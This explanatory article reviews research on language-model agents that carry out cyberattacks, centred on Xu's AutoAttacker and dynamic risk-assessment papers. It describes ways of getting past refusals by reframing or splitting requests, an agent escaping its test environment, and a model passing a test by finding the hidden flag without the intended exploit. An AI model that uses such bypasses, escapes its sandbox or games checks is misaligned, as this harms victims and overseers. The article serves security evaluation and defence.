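# Jiacen Xu on cyberattacks with language models and what risk evaluations miss

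## Xu's work and the claim that attacks will need less skill

Jiacen Xu is a computer security researcher who studies how far language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Xu studied for a doctorate under Zhou Li at the University of California, Irvine. Xu's papers from that period include work on intrusion detection, which means spotting an attacker from odd patterns in computer and network records. Xu turned to attacks during a summer internship at Microsoft Research in 2023. All five mentors Xu lists for that internship co-wrote a paper on automated attacks the following year. By 2025 Xu's listed affiliation was Microsoft.

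In *AUTOATTACKER* (2024), Xu, Stokes and colleagues built a system that attacked machines inside a small test network with little or no human help, and on that basis they warned about who will be able to mount such attacks in future. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Xu and five co-authors (Xu is listed third) argue that tests of how dangerous a model is must allow for attackers who improve their tools.

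Both papers deal with language-model agents. In an agent, the model works in a loop, choosing an action, such as typing a command, and using the result to choose the next one. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a way of working. Commercial models usually also have safeguards, such as refusal training and content filters, to refuse or block harmful requests.

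### The 2024 forecast

A break-in at a company usually has two stages. The intruder first gets a foothold, often with a deceptive email. In the second stage, called the post-breach attack, the intruder gains privileges on the machine, steals passwords, moves to other machines and finally steals or locks the data. By early 2024 other researchers had shown that language models could help with the first stage by writing phishing emails and malware. The second stage still needed a person at the keyboard, because every network is different and each step calls for judgement.

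Xu and colleagues expected that to change. As models improve, they wrote, attacks on organisations may go from "rare, expert-led events to frequent, automated operations requiring no expertise". This forecast is about models later than GPT-4, the best one they tested. It combines automation with a lower need for expertise, but the first can happen without the second. If software can run an attack from start to finish but still needs an expert to set it up, attacks get faster and cheaper while the number of attackers stays about the same. That number grows only if people without the expertise can get the same result.

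They also had a defensive use in mind. Many organisations employ a red team, security staff who attack their own organisation, with permission, to find its weaknesses. People with the skills for this work are also scarce, and an automated system could let a small team test far more of a network.

### How AutoAttacker works

GPT-4 performed poorly when the researchers asked it directly for attack commands. It refused most of the requests, and once they found a way around the refusals, it gave long answers from which a program could not easily extract the command. It sometimes lost track, mid-task, of which system it was working in. It could process only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time, too few for the full history of an attack. Such errors matter more in an attack than in conversation because an attack fails if any of its steps fails, and one typo can be enough to make a step fail.

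AutoAttacker splits the job into four parts. A summariser condenses the history so far and the latest command's output into a short account of the situation. A planner uses that account and the goal to propose the next action, with a sentence on its purpose. An experience manager stores actions that worked in the past. It scores how close each stored action's purpose is in meaning to that of the proposed action, and returns the three closest matches. A navigator then has the language model choose between the proposed action and the three matches, runs the chosen action, and the loop starts again.

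To fill the store, the researchers first ran the system on simple tasks, such as writing a file or gaining privileges, that are often steps in larger ones.

The test had 14 tasks, five basic and nine complex. They ranged from planting a file to encrypting a victim's data, as ransomware does, and taking over the server that manages accounts for the whole network. The targets were virtual machines running Windows and Linux, cut off from the internet. Each task was run three times, with at most 30 interactions with the model per run.

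Xu and colleagues report a perfect score for GPT-4 at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's answers vary least, but their table shows 41 successes in 42 runs. The one failure was in an attack through a known flaw in a common piece of logging software, which succeeded in two of three runs. They also write that GPT-4 finished every task within 15 rounds, though the ransomware task took 17 on average. These errors don't change the overall result much. At the two higher temperatures, GPT-4 succeeded in 39 of 42 runs. GPT-3.5 completed only three of the tasks even once, and Meta's two Llama 2 models, the open alternatives at the time, completed none. The paper gives costs for eight of the tasks, and the most expensive cost $4.04.

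The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is the experiment's best support for the forecast. Only the model changed, not the scaffolding, and the score rose from near zero to near the maximum. The researchers inferred that later models would go further.

### Where the expertise came from

But none of this shows that the attacker needs no expertise. Researchers from Irvine and Microsoft built the system, chose the tasks and ran them, and no novice took part. The researchers switched off protections such as antivirus software, and for tasks that follow a break-in, they gave the system its initial access. The system did much of its work through Metasploit, a standard collection of ready-made attacks that, as the researchers point out, security products generally detect and block.

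The researchers' instructions also supplied some of the skill. In the main test they gave the planner a "detailed objective", where a less expert operator might have given only a brief statement of the goal. The instructions specified a particular password-stealing tool, though at higher temperatures GPT-4 sometimes ignored this and tried a less effective one. Someone who can write that instruction already knows a fair amount about how the attack works.

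To separate the effect of the instructions from that of the rest of the system, the researchers ran the ransomware task at temperature 0, described the goal either briefly or in detail, and removed the summariser or the store of past successes.

| Goal | Store of past successes | Summariser | Successful runs | Average interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 | 7 |
| Brief | No | Yes | 0 of 3 | n/a |
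| Brief | Yes | No | 1 of 3 | 10 |
| Detailed | No | Yes | 3 of 3 | 15 |
| Detailed | No | No | 2 of 3 | 15 |

The system failed every time when given a brief goal and no store. Adding the store or writing out the goal in detail fixed this. So the system needed knowledge of how to carry out the attack, but the person giving the orders did not have to supply it. The exact scores deserve little weight because they come from only three runs of a single task.

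This gives defenders of the forecast a good reply to the complaint about expert instructions. Once someone has built expertise into a tool, other people can use the tool without that expertise. The prices fit that reading. With the store, the ransomware task cost $1.70 instead of $4.04. The lower figure excludes the $8.23 spent on the seven earlier tasks that filled the store, so on these numbers the store pays for itself by the fourth attack. The experiment did not test whether the store would help on a different network. The system filled it on the same test network that it then attacked, and a record of what worked in one company may be less useful in another.

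A later system provides more convincing evidence for reusable expertise. In *Incalmo*, a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) put the expertise into code. Their language model only plans broad steps, such as scanning a network or infecting a machine, and small specialised programs carry out each step according to expert practice. They tested the system on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, based partly on reports of real breaches such as the 2017 theft of personal data from Equifax, a credit bureau. Incalmo captured at least one critical asset in 37 of the networks, while the best earlier system, running on the same language model, did so in 3. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

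Singer and colleagues also found that these specialised programs and the division of labour around them mattered more than the size of the model. Even a small, cheap model succeeded in most of the networks. They have published the code in the hope that defenders will use it. The attacks relied on known vulnerabilities, so the results are not evidence about well-patched networks. But people who could never have written the specialised programs can now run them. Anthropic expects scaffolding to become what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. If that is right, skill still matters, most of all among the people who build the tools.

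### What models have done since

GPT-4's scores are now out of date. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 81 papers on systems of this kind, only two of them from 2023 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Many researchers test their agents on capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises that a player solves by finding a hidden text string. He, Dong and colleagues conclude that results on these exercises tend to overstate what an agent can do in the real world, which is a reason to give more weight to tests on whole networks.

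Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested an agent on a practice network that imitates the account system of a company running Microsoft software. Like Xu's team, they assumed that the attacker was already inside the network. The agent took over accounts without human help, came up with plausible passwords from the context, and installed missing tools. It cost about as much as a professional tester, and often much less. It also followed dead ends and lost information between planning and execution, and Happe and Cito thought it unsafe to run without a human watching.

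The largest jump came in 2026. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had first seen a model complete its attack on a small, weakly defended network only that April. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

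The institute's test lacked some of what had helped AutoAttacker. Xu's team had turned protections off, whereas the institute spent five months building and securing its network and did not plant a way in. The OpenAI models also built and repaired their own tools, while AutoAttacker had relied on ready-made ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other conditions that still favoured the attacker: the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The result therefore does not show what a member of the public could do with the released model against a company that is watching for attacks.

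Nobody helped the models along the way, which is the important fact for the claim about skill. An earlier study from the same institute also suggests that attacks will need less skill. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that ten times as much computing per attempt raised performance by up to 59%. The operator had to pay for the extra computing but needed no particular technical skill to get that gain.

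### Whether novices gain

A model that can do the work alone ought to help a novice more than an expert, who could have done much of it anyway. The evidence from studies of people is mixed and depends heavily on when it was collected.

The AI Security Institute commissioned the most direct test, a randomised trial, from RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, set cybersecurity challenges to 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use chatbots running models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The benefit for completing a whole attack was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest one, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained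 participants. The 2024 forecast implies a larger gain for novices, but the evidence for it here is weak. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the chatbots helped them start more than finish. Refusals also slowed people down, and half of the participants with AI access met at least one.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on models available in April 2026. They report the results in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of security. People with a chatbot and eight hours had mostly failed at the harder ones. Part of the difference must come from newer models and part from the agent, which carries out steps that a chatbot only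 explains. The retest cannot separate the two effects. It also included no novices, since RAND's own researchers ran the agent and stepped in when a process hung.

Studies of people working in the field have mostly found that AI helps those who are already skilled more than those who aren't. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, researchers from three British universities searched a database of over 100 million cybercrime forum posts for discussion of AI since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found that coding assistants were useful mainly to criminals who already had skills. They think one reason is that most cybercrime has long relied on ready-made tools that require little skill, so AI had less of a barrier to lower. That is a fair objection to a general claim that AI will reduce the skill cybercrime requires, but it applies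 less to the 2024 forecast, which concerned hands-on work inside an organisation's network.

IT Brief New Zealand, in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), reported a similar pattern from a capture-the-flag competition where 120 of the 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot and weaker teams less. The organiser, Hack The Box, sells security training, so it has an interest in the finding. Student competitions at Carnegie Mellon suggest something different. The median time to a first solution of a hard challenge was down to five minutes in 2026, and Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill or Shortcut?* that students can now get the right answer without building the skill.

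The evidence from the forum posts and the competition in particular may be going out of date, since most of it predates the agent that RAND retested. By June 2026, at least one novice had been documented doing real damage. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how OALABS, a security research group, recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server that the attacker had used. The attacker often typed only vague requests and left the agents to look for weaknesses and write the code to exploit them.

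The same logs revealed the attacker's identity and location, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*. Staying hidden is also a skill, but AutoAttacker's test machines, RAND's challenges and the institute's network could not measure it because none of them had a defender watching for attacks.

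## Weak safeguards, proposed defences and the attacker's advantage

The attacker whose sessions OALABS recovered was using commercial models, which their developers train to refuse this kind of work. Xu's 2024 paper had already found such refusals easy to get round. Xu and colleagues reported that four models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2) refused nearly all of ten attack questions when asked plainly, but answered all ten once the researchers reframed the request. Both Llama models, however, made up commands or ignored the requested format. Neither completed a single attack task, so lack of skill held them back more than refusal did.

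A safeguard that attackers can eventually beat may still be worth having. The researchers rejected one existing method of getting past refusals because it took about 16 attempts and worked only about 60% of the time. They point out that repeated attempts slow an attack and can expose the attacker.

Companies now also use classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies for signs of misuse. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse classifiers improve. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause covers only new models. Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model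 by at least six weeks, which does not affect the availability of its current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Stricter filters can hinder defenders. In July 2026 an OpenAI test of cyber capabilities got out of its test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Siddik (2026) reports in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Siddik treats the published accounts of the incident as preliminary.

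### Four defences

Xu and colleagues discuss four defences against systems like theirs but tested none of them. Two are for model providers, and two are for the organisations under attack.

Providers could check a model's output before the user sees it, but they would need to distinguish attacks from legitimate work, which is often impossible from the command alone. One of the ten test questions asked only how to upload a file with a standard tool, which a security tester might do with full permission. The researchers had seen no defence that guarantees a model's safeguards cannot be bypassed, but elsewhere in the paper they say that output checks could work against their own method.

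Providers could also try to make a model "unlearn" what it knows about attack techniques. This might help, because the researchers blame Llama 2's failures mainly on poor knowledge of attack tools. But they object that it is hard to verify whether a model has lost the knowledge. An agent may also be able to look up what it lacks. In one task, GPT-4 asked for an attack module that does not exist, received an error, searched the tool's catalogue and found the right one. Removing this knowledge would also hurt defenders, who need models that recognise attacks.

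The third defence is to detect traffic between the attackers' model and the victim's network. Xu and colleagues expect attackers to run the model outside that network to keep defenders from studying their latest tools. Every result and instruction then has to cross the network's border, and defenders can look for that traffic with methods they already use to detect remote control by human intruders. But intruders can disguise the traffic. The agent in the July 2026 incident reportedly ran its control channel over public online services and kept moving it.

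Attackers may soon no longer need to keep the model outside the target network. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of attack agents, describes Hackphyr, a small open model that researchers trained further for network attacks. It matched GPT-4 on network intrusion scenarios and runs on a single graphics processor. An attacker who took over a machine with such a processor could run a similar model inside the network, so its instructions would not have to cross the network's border.

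Finally, defenders could watch their computers and networks for commands that a language model seems to have made up. The researchers expected existing methods for detecting invented text to work on commands too. But in their own example, GPT-4 asked for the nonexistent module in a tool on the attacker's machine, so the victim's records would have held no trace of the mistake. This defence will also become less useful as models make fewer errors.

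The paper therefore places continuous monitoring in the defender's network. The only measures it proposes for providers are checking outputs and removing knowledge from models. It does not propose that they monitor how customers use those models. The later risk assessment paper by Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), with Xu as third author, is about how evaluators should test models.

### The cost of watching

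Xu and colleagues thought attackers would keep the advantage even if defenders also used language models. An attacker needs the model only briefly after breaking in, but a defender does not know when that will happen and so has to run a similar model continuously to catch a rare event. The researchers concluded that companies might need much more secure networks, which would cost more to design and run and would make the companies less productive.

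This argument is about both cost and rarity. The cost depends on how much of a network's activity a language model has to read, and a later paper by some of the same researchers suggests that this can be very little. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), on which Xu is the third of six authors, presents SHIELD, a system that looks for intrusions in computer logs. The researchers estimate that one of their test logs would come to 32.76 million tokens, while GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, can take in 128,000 at a time.

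SHIELD cuts the log down before passing it to the language model. A much smaller model, trained on normal activity, scores each event by how unusual it is. The system divides the log into half-hour windows and keeps at most the three with the highest scores. The language model then picks out suspicious commands from these windows, and the system gathers up to 500 events connected to them. It also looks up how often the same commands appeared during normal activity. The language model uses this information to list the files, programs and addresses involved in the attack, name its stages and write an account of what happened.

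The table gives results for six logs, with counts of items such as files and processes. The first three logs come from an exercise run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and the others from a simulated attack dataset. The rival system is ORTHRUS for the DARPA logs and NodLink for the rest.

| Log | SHIELD: malicious items found | SHIELD: missed | SHIELD: false alarms | Rival: found | Rival: false alarms |
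|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 15 | 32 | 0 | 16 | 15 |
| THEIA | 68 | 55 | 3 | 26 | 37 |
| TRACE | 723 | 33 | 3 | 3 | 159 |
| HW17 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 138 |
| HW20 | 22 | 16 | 6 | 34 | 380 |
| WIN10 | 29 | 107 | 42 | 91 | 560 |

SHIELD raised far fewer false alarms than its rivals but often missed much of the attack. Its worst result was on WIN10, where three attacks overlapped, a situation Sun and colleagues consider rare in practice. In each of the ten logs in a third dataset, more than 90% of the events it flagged were malicious. A security team can begin an investigation from a single correct alarm, so the misses matter less than they seem to. SHIELD also worked fairly well when the researchers tried to hide an attack in the CADETS log by adding 4,000 fake events. It found 14 malicious items instead of 15 and raised three false alarms.

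The language model cost about $0.05 for a log of more than 9.5 million events and $0.03 for each of two much smaller logs. AutoAttacker's ransomware attack cost a few dollars, although with a different model at earlier prices. SHIELD's figures leave out the hardware for the smaller model and the work of collecting logs, and a large company has many machines to monitor. Even so, they weaken the argument about cost, because a large language model doesn't have to do the constant monitoring.

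The rarity of attacks remains a problem. Every log in these tests contained an attack, whereas on most days a real network has none and every alarm is false. The tests did not measure how many alarms SHIELD would raise on such days. It could raise quite a few, because a window counts as suspicious if it scores above the average for normal windows, and many normal windows will. In early trials without SHIELD's filtering, Sun and colleagues found that when a log contained no attack, language models tended to call unusual but harmless activity malicious. SHIELD's record of normal behaviour should reduce this, since false alarms rose sharply when the record was removed. The limit of three windows is another weakness, because a slow attacker will leave some traces in windows that the language model never reads.

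### Using the attack software for defence

Defenders can also run the attack software themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest that AutoAttacker could help red teams and show defenders what automated attacks look like before criminals start using them. Defenders could, for example, use the recorded attacks to test a system like SHIELD.

In this use the defender no longer has to wait for a rare event, because a red team chooses when to attack. Like an attacker, it pays for the model only for a short time, and at a few dollars per attack it can repeat the test whenever the network changes. It also starts with advantages that an intruder lacks, such as permission and a map of the network. A red team could learn less from AutoAttacker itself, because it relied on known attacks against machines with their protections turned off, and a company mostly wants to know what gets past its protections.

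Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it. If automated tools find flaws faster than people can repair them, the backlog grows. Until users install a fix, an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it.

Such a backlog is a weaker objection to red-team tests inside a company's own network. Organisations that share flawed software have to wait for its maintainers to fix it. But after a break-in, intruders also exploit the company's own mistakes, such as reused passwords and accounts with too many privileges, which the company can correct without waiting for anyone if it has the staff.

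### What providers can see

Providers of hosted models can see attacks in a way that victims and red teams cannot, because every request passes through the providers' servers. The best-known example is Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes a group that used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work while people stepped in at a few important decisions. Xu and colleagues had forecast this kind of automation, though here a well-resourced group used it rather than novices.

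The attackers had got past Claude's refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into small tasks that looked harmless. This is harder to catch with a filter that checks each request separately than by reviewing all of an account's activity. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities. Monitoring caught the campaign, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. The report also cannot show how many campaigns Anthropic misses, since a provider can describe only those it detects.

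Claude also made things up during the campaign, sometimes claiming to have login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. This supports the idea behind the fourth defence in the 2024 paper, because a failed login can show up in the victim's records, unlike a mistake on the attacker's own machine.

Providers can monitor only the models they host. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download them and run the model on private hardware. The developer then sees no requests and has no account to close. The user can also modify the model, including its safeguards. Hackphyr shows that such a model can be small and still match the GPT-4 of its time at network attacks. If providers get better at catching misuse, they may push capable attackers towards private models, although those attackers would then lose access to the strongest hosted ones.

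Defenders also have good reason to want open-weight models. Logs contain user names and internal addresses, and Sun and colleagues warn that sending them to an outside provider puts privacy at risk. DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that SHIELD uses by default, did about as well as the closed models they tested, so an organisation with enough hardware could run it and keep its logs in-house.

### What researchers disclose

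Providers also need to hear about ways around their safeguards, but researchers who find them rarely report telling the provider. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present agents for attacking computer systems. Of these papers, 57% acknowledge that others could misuse the work, but only 15% report a concrete measure against this. In 17%, the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of those papers reports telling the provider. By contrast, 91% of all the papers describe how the researchers protected their own test environment.

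The gap between 57% and 15% depends on what counts as a concrete measure. Happe and Cito count disclosing a vulnerability or a bypass, restricting access to the system, and giving defenders advice specific to language models. If general security advice is included, the 15% becomes 33%. They recorded only what was written in the papers, and they treat an omission as a gap in reporting, not evidence of misconduct. Some researchers may have told a provider privately without mentioning it in their paper.

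AutoAttacker does better than most papers in the audit. It is the only one of the 54 to mention any ethics review, although the audit considered a review relevant to only ten of them. Xu's team took its plans to a board with ethics and security representatives before starting work. The board allowed the study because the organisation needed to know what models could do against networks, including its own. Security staff approved the isolated test network, which kept the attacks from escaping. AutoAttacker is also one of only two papers to say that better models will make misuse of the work more dangerous, and one of four to offer defenders advice specific to language models.

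That advice makes up the section on defences, so a few paragraphs of untested ideas were enough to place AutoAttacker among the 15%. The ethics review and the isolated network made the experiment safer, but they don't stop someone else from building a similar system. The audit also lists the paper among those whose researchers bypassed safeguards and did not report telling the provider. The researchers did not release their code, but they printed their attack instructions in the paper.

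Since 2026, six leading security conferences have had ethics rules and reserved the right to reject papers that break them. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because researchers can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms. They want researchers to report bypasses to providers as they would report a software flaw, and to give providers time to respond before the details become widely known.

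## Why a fixed test understates what an attacker can do

The tests a developer runs before releasing a model help determine how strong its safeguards need to be. For example, OpenAI tested whether o3 and o4-mini could carry out cyberattacks, and reported the results in the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the safety report that accompanied the models in April 2025. It concluded that neither model reached its High level in cybersecurity or the two other areas of risk it tracks, so its own rules did not require a report on safeguards. If a test like this understates what an attacker could do with a model, the safeguards may be too weak.

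In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Wei and colleagues argue that most fixed tests understate what an attacker can do. In these static evaluations, testers run one fixed agent a set number of times and record the score. But an attacker who gets a poor score can change the agent and try again. They therefore propose a dynamic risk assessment, which measures how far an attacker with a stated budget can improve the agent.

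### Why improving an agent pays

An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, for example because a password opens the account or a decrypted message is readable. Wei and colleagues call a reliable signal of this kind a verifier. With a verifier, an attacker can run an agent hundreds of times and have software pick out the successful attempt. Someone who uses a model to draft a legal argument has no such check and has to judge every draft themselves.

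Wei and colleagues describe the verifiers in cybersecurity tasks as perfect, which is a little too strong. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card* describes an exercise in which the model was supposed to exploit a flaw in a program. It instead found the hidden string by searching the computer's files, and so passed without a working exploit. That is mostly a problem for testers, since an attacker who gets a file by another route still has the file. But some of an attacker's goals give no clear signal of success. An intruder who wants to stay hidden may not learn that defenders are watching until the defenders cut off access.

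Repeated attempts cost money, but the possible profit gives attackers a reason to pay for them. Ransomware alone brings in more than a billion dollars a year. If a break-in is worth $100,000 to a criminal, an extra attempt that raises the chance of success by one percentage point is worth up to $1,000, and AutoAttacker's runs cost a few dollars each. Many software companies also pay outsiders who report flaws, so honest researchers have a reason to spend money looking for them too.

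### Whether the attacker can try again

Repeated attempts help only if a failure leaves the target unchanged. An online account that locks after several wrong passwords is a stateful environment, meaning it keeps the effects of earlier attempts. A password-protected file that the attacker has copied is resettable, because the attacker can keep guessing unnoticed. Wei and colleagues simplify this by allowing one attempt at a stateful target and many at a resettable one.

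Many real targets fall in between. A login page usually allows a few mistakes. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can also try again with each new victim.

An attacker with only one chance at a target can still rehearse. Wei and colleagues assume that attackers can gather information about a target, build a copy and practise on it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had trouble connecting to the program it was meant to attack, so it wrote its own version with the same flaw and tried its exploit there. Rehearsal helps more when the copy closely matches the original, and a company's internal network is much harder to copy than a single program.

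The paper therefore separates computing power used during an attack, which helps with the task at hand, from computing power used beforehand, which can produce a better agent for use against many targets. AutoAttacker's store of past successes was an early version of the latter.

### Five changes an attacker can make

Wei and colleagues describe an agent's work as two nested loops. The inner loop is the usual cycle of action and result, which continues until the agent succeeds or has used N rounds. The outer loop then clears the agent's memory and starts a new attempt, up to k attempts in total. With 20 rounds and 12 attempts, an agent can take up to 240 actions.

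An attacker can raise the number of attempts or the number of rounds. More attempts help if the model varies its approach enough for one of them to work. More rounds give the agent time to react to what it finds, but some agents get stuck repeating the same command and gain nothing from the extra time.

After a failed attempt, the attacker can also have the model read the record of what happened and revise its instructions for the next attempt. A human expert could make these revisions by hand, but in the paper the model makes them alone.

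The other changes come before the attack and need practice tasks. The attacker can run the agent on these tasks and train the model further on the successful attempts. This requires access to the model's parameters or to a developer's service that lets customers train its model. An attacker without either can redesign the scaffolding. The model proposes a new way of working, such as comparing several possible actions before choosing one, and software scores the proposal on the practice tasks. The model uses the scores so far to make its next proposal.

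| Change | When the attacker spends the computing power | Use against a target that cannot be reset |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | During the attack | None |
| More rounds per attempt | During the attack | Some, but the agent cannot undo a mistake |
| Instructions revised after failure | During the attack | None on the target itself |
| Training on the agent's own successes | Before the attack | Yes |
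| Redesigned scaffolding | Before the attack | Yes |

In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a shorter account for general readers, Wei uses "bubble" to mean the space around a model that an attacker can reach through such changes. A developer enlarges the bubble by offering a training service or allowing repeated queries.

### Counting attempts

Testers usually report the effect of repeated attempts as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. They could make exactly k attempts and see whether any worked, but a single lucky or unlucky attempt could then decide the result. They get a steadier estimate by recording more attempts than they need. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, then

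pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the record are all failures.

Suppose an agent makes 12 attempts at a task and succeeds in three. Nine of the 12 attempts failed, so pass@1 is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. There are 792 ways to choose five of the 12 attempts, and 126 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 84%. The agent is the same in both cases, and the attacker only makes four more attempts. To score a whole set of tasks, testers average the results.

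The formula uses only the recorded attempts. If all 12 had failed, it would give zero for any k up to 12, even for an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. An attacker who can make several hundred attempts may well solve a task that the agent failed every time in the test.

The formula also assumes that the attempts are interchangeable, but they aren't if the agent's instructions change after each failure. Suppose the agent in the example failed nine times and then succeeded three times because its instructions had been revised based on those failures. The formula would still give an 84% chance of success within five attempts, but an attacker starting from the beginning would have failed all five. When instructions are revised, Wei and colleagues therefore measure the share of tasks the agent has solved by its kth attempt. This requires more testing, because a second estimate means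 running the whole sequence again.

It follows that a pass@k score from identical attempts, however many there are, cannot show what an attacker who learns from failure would achieve.

### What evaluators had tested by early 2025

Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations, four by academic researchers and three by AI companies or government institutes. Six allowed repeated attempts or varied the number of rounds. By the paper's count, none tested revised instructions, training the agent on its own successes, or redesigned scaffolding.

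OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag task 16 times and reported pass@12. Anthropic reported metrics from pass@5 to pass@30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depending on the task. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, were the most thorough of the three on this point when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 public tasks, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and reported how the success rate rose with the number of messages. On average, o1 solved 35% of the tasks in a single attempt and 45% at least once in ten attempts. It also kept solving new tasks at message counts where the other models had levelled off.

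The comparison is slightly unfair to the testers, because they did improve their agents. They did so mostly by hand and before the final test. Staff at the two institutes studied o1's runs on practice tasks, adjusted the instructions and the test environment, and ran everything again. They had limited time, and the UK institute tried only one type of agent. OpenAI tried further training, scaffolding and different instructions "where relevant", but its report does not give the effect of each on the cyber scores.

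Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the Incalmo software for attacks on three simulated networks. The model achieved every objective in two of them, with five attempts at each. Without Incalmo, it failed all four tasks in another set of network tests, even with 30 attempts. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that new scaffolding such as Incalmo can sometimes let a model complete attacks that it would not complete with more attempts alone.

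Other reviewers also found gaps in the companies' reports. In its 2025 comparison, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, noted that one developer had tested a version of its model without safeguards but did not mention training it for particular tasks. The institute found no reported tests from some other companies.

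OpenAI and Anthropic call their scores lower bounds, and US AISI and UK AISI warn that theirs may understate what o1 can do. But their reports don't show how much more an attacker could achieve with a given sum of money, which Wei and colleagues set out to measure.

### Outside help, budgets and the law

In their experiment, Wei and colleagues let the agent learn from its target and from the verifier, but not from an expert or a stronger model. They also limited it to the equivalent of eight hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI processor. That much computing cost less than $36.

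They ruled out help so that any improvement would come from the model itself. If an agent succeeds only after an expert rewrites its instructions, it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes from the model. OpenAI similarly left web browsing out of its capture-the-flag results because the model could have looked up the answers online.

Courts may face the same difficulty. Under US tort law, a developer's liability for negligence depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer can more easily foresee a change that costs $36 than one that costs millions, so Wei suggests that the full range of cheap changes may be a better guide to foreseeability than a single test score. The paper cites RAND's guide for developers and policymakers, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, on this point.

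California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to explain how their tests dealt with modifications after training. Anyone who fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new data) with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. The budget in the paper buys roughly a millionth of that computing power, so the changes it pays for fall far below the point at which responsibility would have passed to someone else. This limit did not apply to scaffolding, because the bill covered any copy of a model combined with other software. But the bill excluded harm from such a combination if the model had not materially contributed to it, and the ban on outside help is meant to remove that kind of doubt about the model's contribution.

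Liability could also discourage the tests that Wei and colleagues want. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that tort law will largely govern the most advanced models until regulation arrives, but that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A developer who finds that spending $36 makes a model much more dangerous has also produced evidence that the danger was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, also the lead author of the RAND guide, therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

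Wei and colleagues also argue that self-improvement without outside help needs no expert knowledge and so could help less skilled attackers. Someone still has to write the software, but the researchers have published theirs, as Incalmo's developers did.

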